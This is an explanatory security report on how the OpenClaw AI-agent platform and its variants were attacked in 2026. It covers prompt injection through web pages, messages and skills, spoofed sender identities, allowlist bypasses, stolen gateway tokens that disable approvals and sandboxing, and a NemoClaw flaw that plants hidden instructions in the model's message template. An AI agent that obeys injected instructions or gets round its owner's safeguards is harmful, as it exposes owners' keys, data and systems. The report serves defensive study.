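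HiddenLayer's report doesn't name the model or say how often the attack worked, so it shows that such a takeover was possible but not how likely it was. The tests by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the likelihood varies a lot with the model and the route. They also discuss a problem with how OpenClaw labels group chat messages, which may partly explain why the ones they sent succeeded. If the program presents a stranger's message to the model in the same way as an owner's instruction, even a cautious model has little basis for telling them apart.

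### Five ways in

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Does the model's behaviour matter? | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open control panel | A gateway reachable from the internet without a login | Not for reading the settings; somewhat for orders typed into the chat | A login, and taking the gateway off the internet |
| Moltbook's database | The website's public key and missing access rules | Not for copying or changing data; yes for harming an agent through an edited post | Row Level Security, and new forum keys |
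| Skill | An owner who installs it | Usually, because the agent has to follow the skill's instructions | Scanning and review, with limited permissions in case both fail |
| Malicious link (CVE-2026-25253) | An owner who clicks it while running an old version | No | Version 2026.1.29 or later |
| Message or web page | A way to put text where the agent will read it | Yes, it decides whether the attack works | No complete repair; sandboxing, approvals and limited permissions reduce the harm |

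A developer or owner could completely fix the faults in the panel, the database and the link, but nobody can fully block attacks through messages and web pages, because an agent has to read content from strangers to answer e-mail or browse the web.

The damage depends much more on what the agent is allowed to do than on how the attacker gets in. Suppose two owners ask their agents to summarise the same hostile page, and both models follow its hidden instructions. The attacker has done the same work in both cases, but the first agent can only read web pages and reply to its owner, so the worst result is a false summary. The second can run commands and send e-mail, so the attacker may steal every key on the machine.

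Whether OpenClaw's safeguards work depends on how an attacker gets in. Its approval prompts and sandbox can stop a model misled by a web page, but an attacker who has stolen the gateway's token, as in the link attack, can switch both off.

SecurityScorecard was therefore right about access but blamed exposed infrastructure too much. O'Reilly's account covers the panel, the database and the link well, but MITRE's account is needed for the web page and skills that work by persuasion.

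### What the bug reports counted

Published reports of security flaws seem to favour O'Reilly. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the system where each flaw lay:

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
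| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| The container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. But that share is a poor measure of risk, because advisories normally describe faults that developers can fix. No change to OpenClaw's code can make a model immune to prompt injection, so this weakness can stay open for years and matter more than many faults that developers fix within a week.

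Some of the ordinary flaws also make prompt injection easier. A recurring cause of the 119 advisories about chat apps was that OpenClaw decided whether to accept a message by checking sender details that the sender could change. This conventional identity mistake lets a stranger's words reach the model as if an approved person had written them.

OpenClaw's command rules also had a conventional weakness. They checked a command by its text, and researchers kept finding ways to rewrite a forbidden command so that it passed. A list of permitted commands therefore protected owners less than it appeared to.

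*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 advisories by 15 May, 132 more than a month earlier. This increase doesn't mean the program was getting worse. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the later growth in their own count to more researchers looking for flaws and a better process for reporting them.

The software around a model can greatly change how often it completes an attacker's task. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 test cases of attacker behaviour on OpenClaw and five related products. With the model Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw completed 8.3 percent of the tasks that involved spreading to other machines. KimiClaw, a hosted service built on OpenClaw, completed 66.7 percent with the same model. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools and long chains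 of actions.

The model also made a difference. OpenClaw completed none of the tasks that involved sending out stolen data with GPT-5.4-Mini, and 20 percent of them with Kimi K2.5. The samples were probably small. The rates for spreading to other machines, for instance, are consistent with one and eight successes out of 12. Differences that large are still unlikely to be chance in KimiClaw's case, but the 20 percent could be a single success in five attempts.

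### Did the weak points move?

By September 2026, most of the faults that auditors found in OpenClaw concerned what the agent may do once it is running. The security company Trail of Bits had examined the program under a scheme described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, in which engineers check findings before passing them to a project's maintainers and help write the fixes. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but OpenAI, which sponsored the scheme, was not a disinterested party because it employs Steinberger.

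The audit results are public mainly through OpenClaw's own account. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that account, lists 24 confirmed flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The developers fixed every flaw that could be fixed.

Restrictions on a user repeatedly failed to carry over when one request started another. For example, an owner might let a colleague ask the agent questions but not change files. If the agent starts a second task to answer the colleague's question, that task runs without the restriction. The auditors also found that the program sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another, and that long-running tasks sometimes kept access the owner had withdrawn.

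These mistakes fit O'Reilly's view that agents suffer from long-known faults, and he had named better permission models among the remedies. They are more likely in a program that splits one request into many steps and may work on it for hours. The audit is weaker evidence about prompt injection, which the summary doesn't list among the recurring faults. Even a program that passes its permissions along correctly can carry out a stranger's request if the model treats it as the owner's.

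The spring and September counts of critical flaws aren't directly comparable, although the fall to zero is encouraging. Suwansathit and colleagues counted seven critical advisories for the gateway alone, from reports that many researchers filed over ten weeks. Trail of Bits did one audit, after the developers had fixed hundreds of flaws.

Version 2026.8.1, better known as OpenClaw 2.0, included the audit's fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that setup now stops a network installation that would expose the program without a login. This prevents new owners from making the most basic form of January's mistake.

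The same release gave outsiders other targets. Several people can now share a session with one agent, but the developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary, so even a colleague with read-only access should be someone the owner trusts. To start faster, the program also keeps a limited, unencrypted copy of recent conversation in the browser's files, where a password stealer on the machine could read it.

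### A flaw beside the sandbox

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's tool for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can use. On 25 August, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) described a flaw in NemoClaw (CVE-2026-65105) that let an attacker target the model without breaking the sandbox.

Some owners run the model on their own computer with Ollama, a program that has no login. The agent's container could not reach Ollama on loopback, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on all of the machine's addresses, much as OpenClaw's Docker setup had done with the gateway. This also switched off one of Ollama's protections against hostile web pages. The installer showed Ollama as running on "localhost", which suggests that only the owner's computer can reach it.

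A malicious page in the owner's browser could then send commands to Ollama and change the template that formats messages for the model. Itach and Luz used this to add a hidden instruction to everything the agent sent. OpenClaw could not detect the change, and a new conversation did not remove it. In their demonstration, the instruction only made the agent add a harmless marker to its answers.

Each of the three views of the danger describes part of the attack. It starts with a service listening where it shouldn't, then changes the text that the model reads, and its consequences depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Itach and Luz call sandboxing "necessary but not sufficient", because a sandboxed agent may still have permission to use a company's source code, chat and cloud accounts. They study the permissions of AI agents and other automated accounts, so they too have a professional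 interest in that conclusion, but it follows from how the attack works.

ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) reports that, by the day of its publication, NVIDIA had released a fix for macOS and Linux but not for Windows. The fix closes the entry point, but if an attacker has already changed the template, its owner must also restore it.
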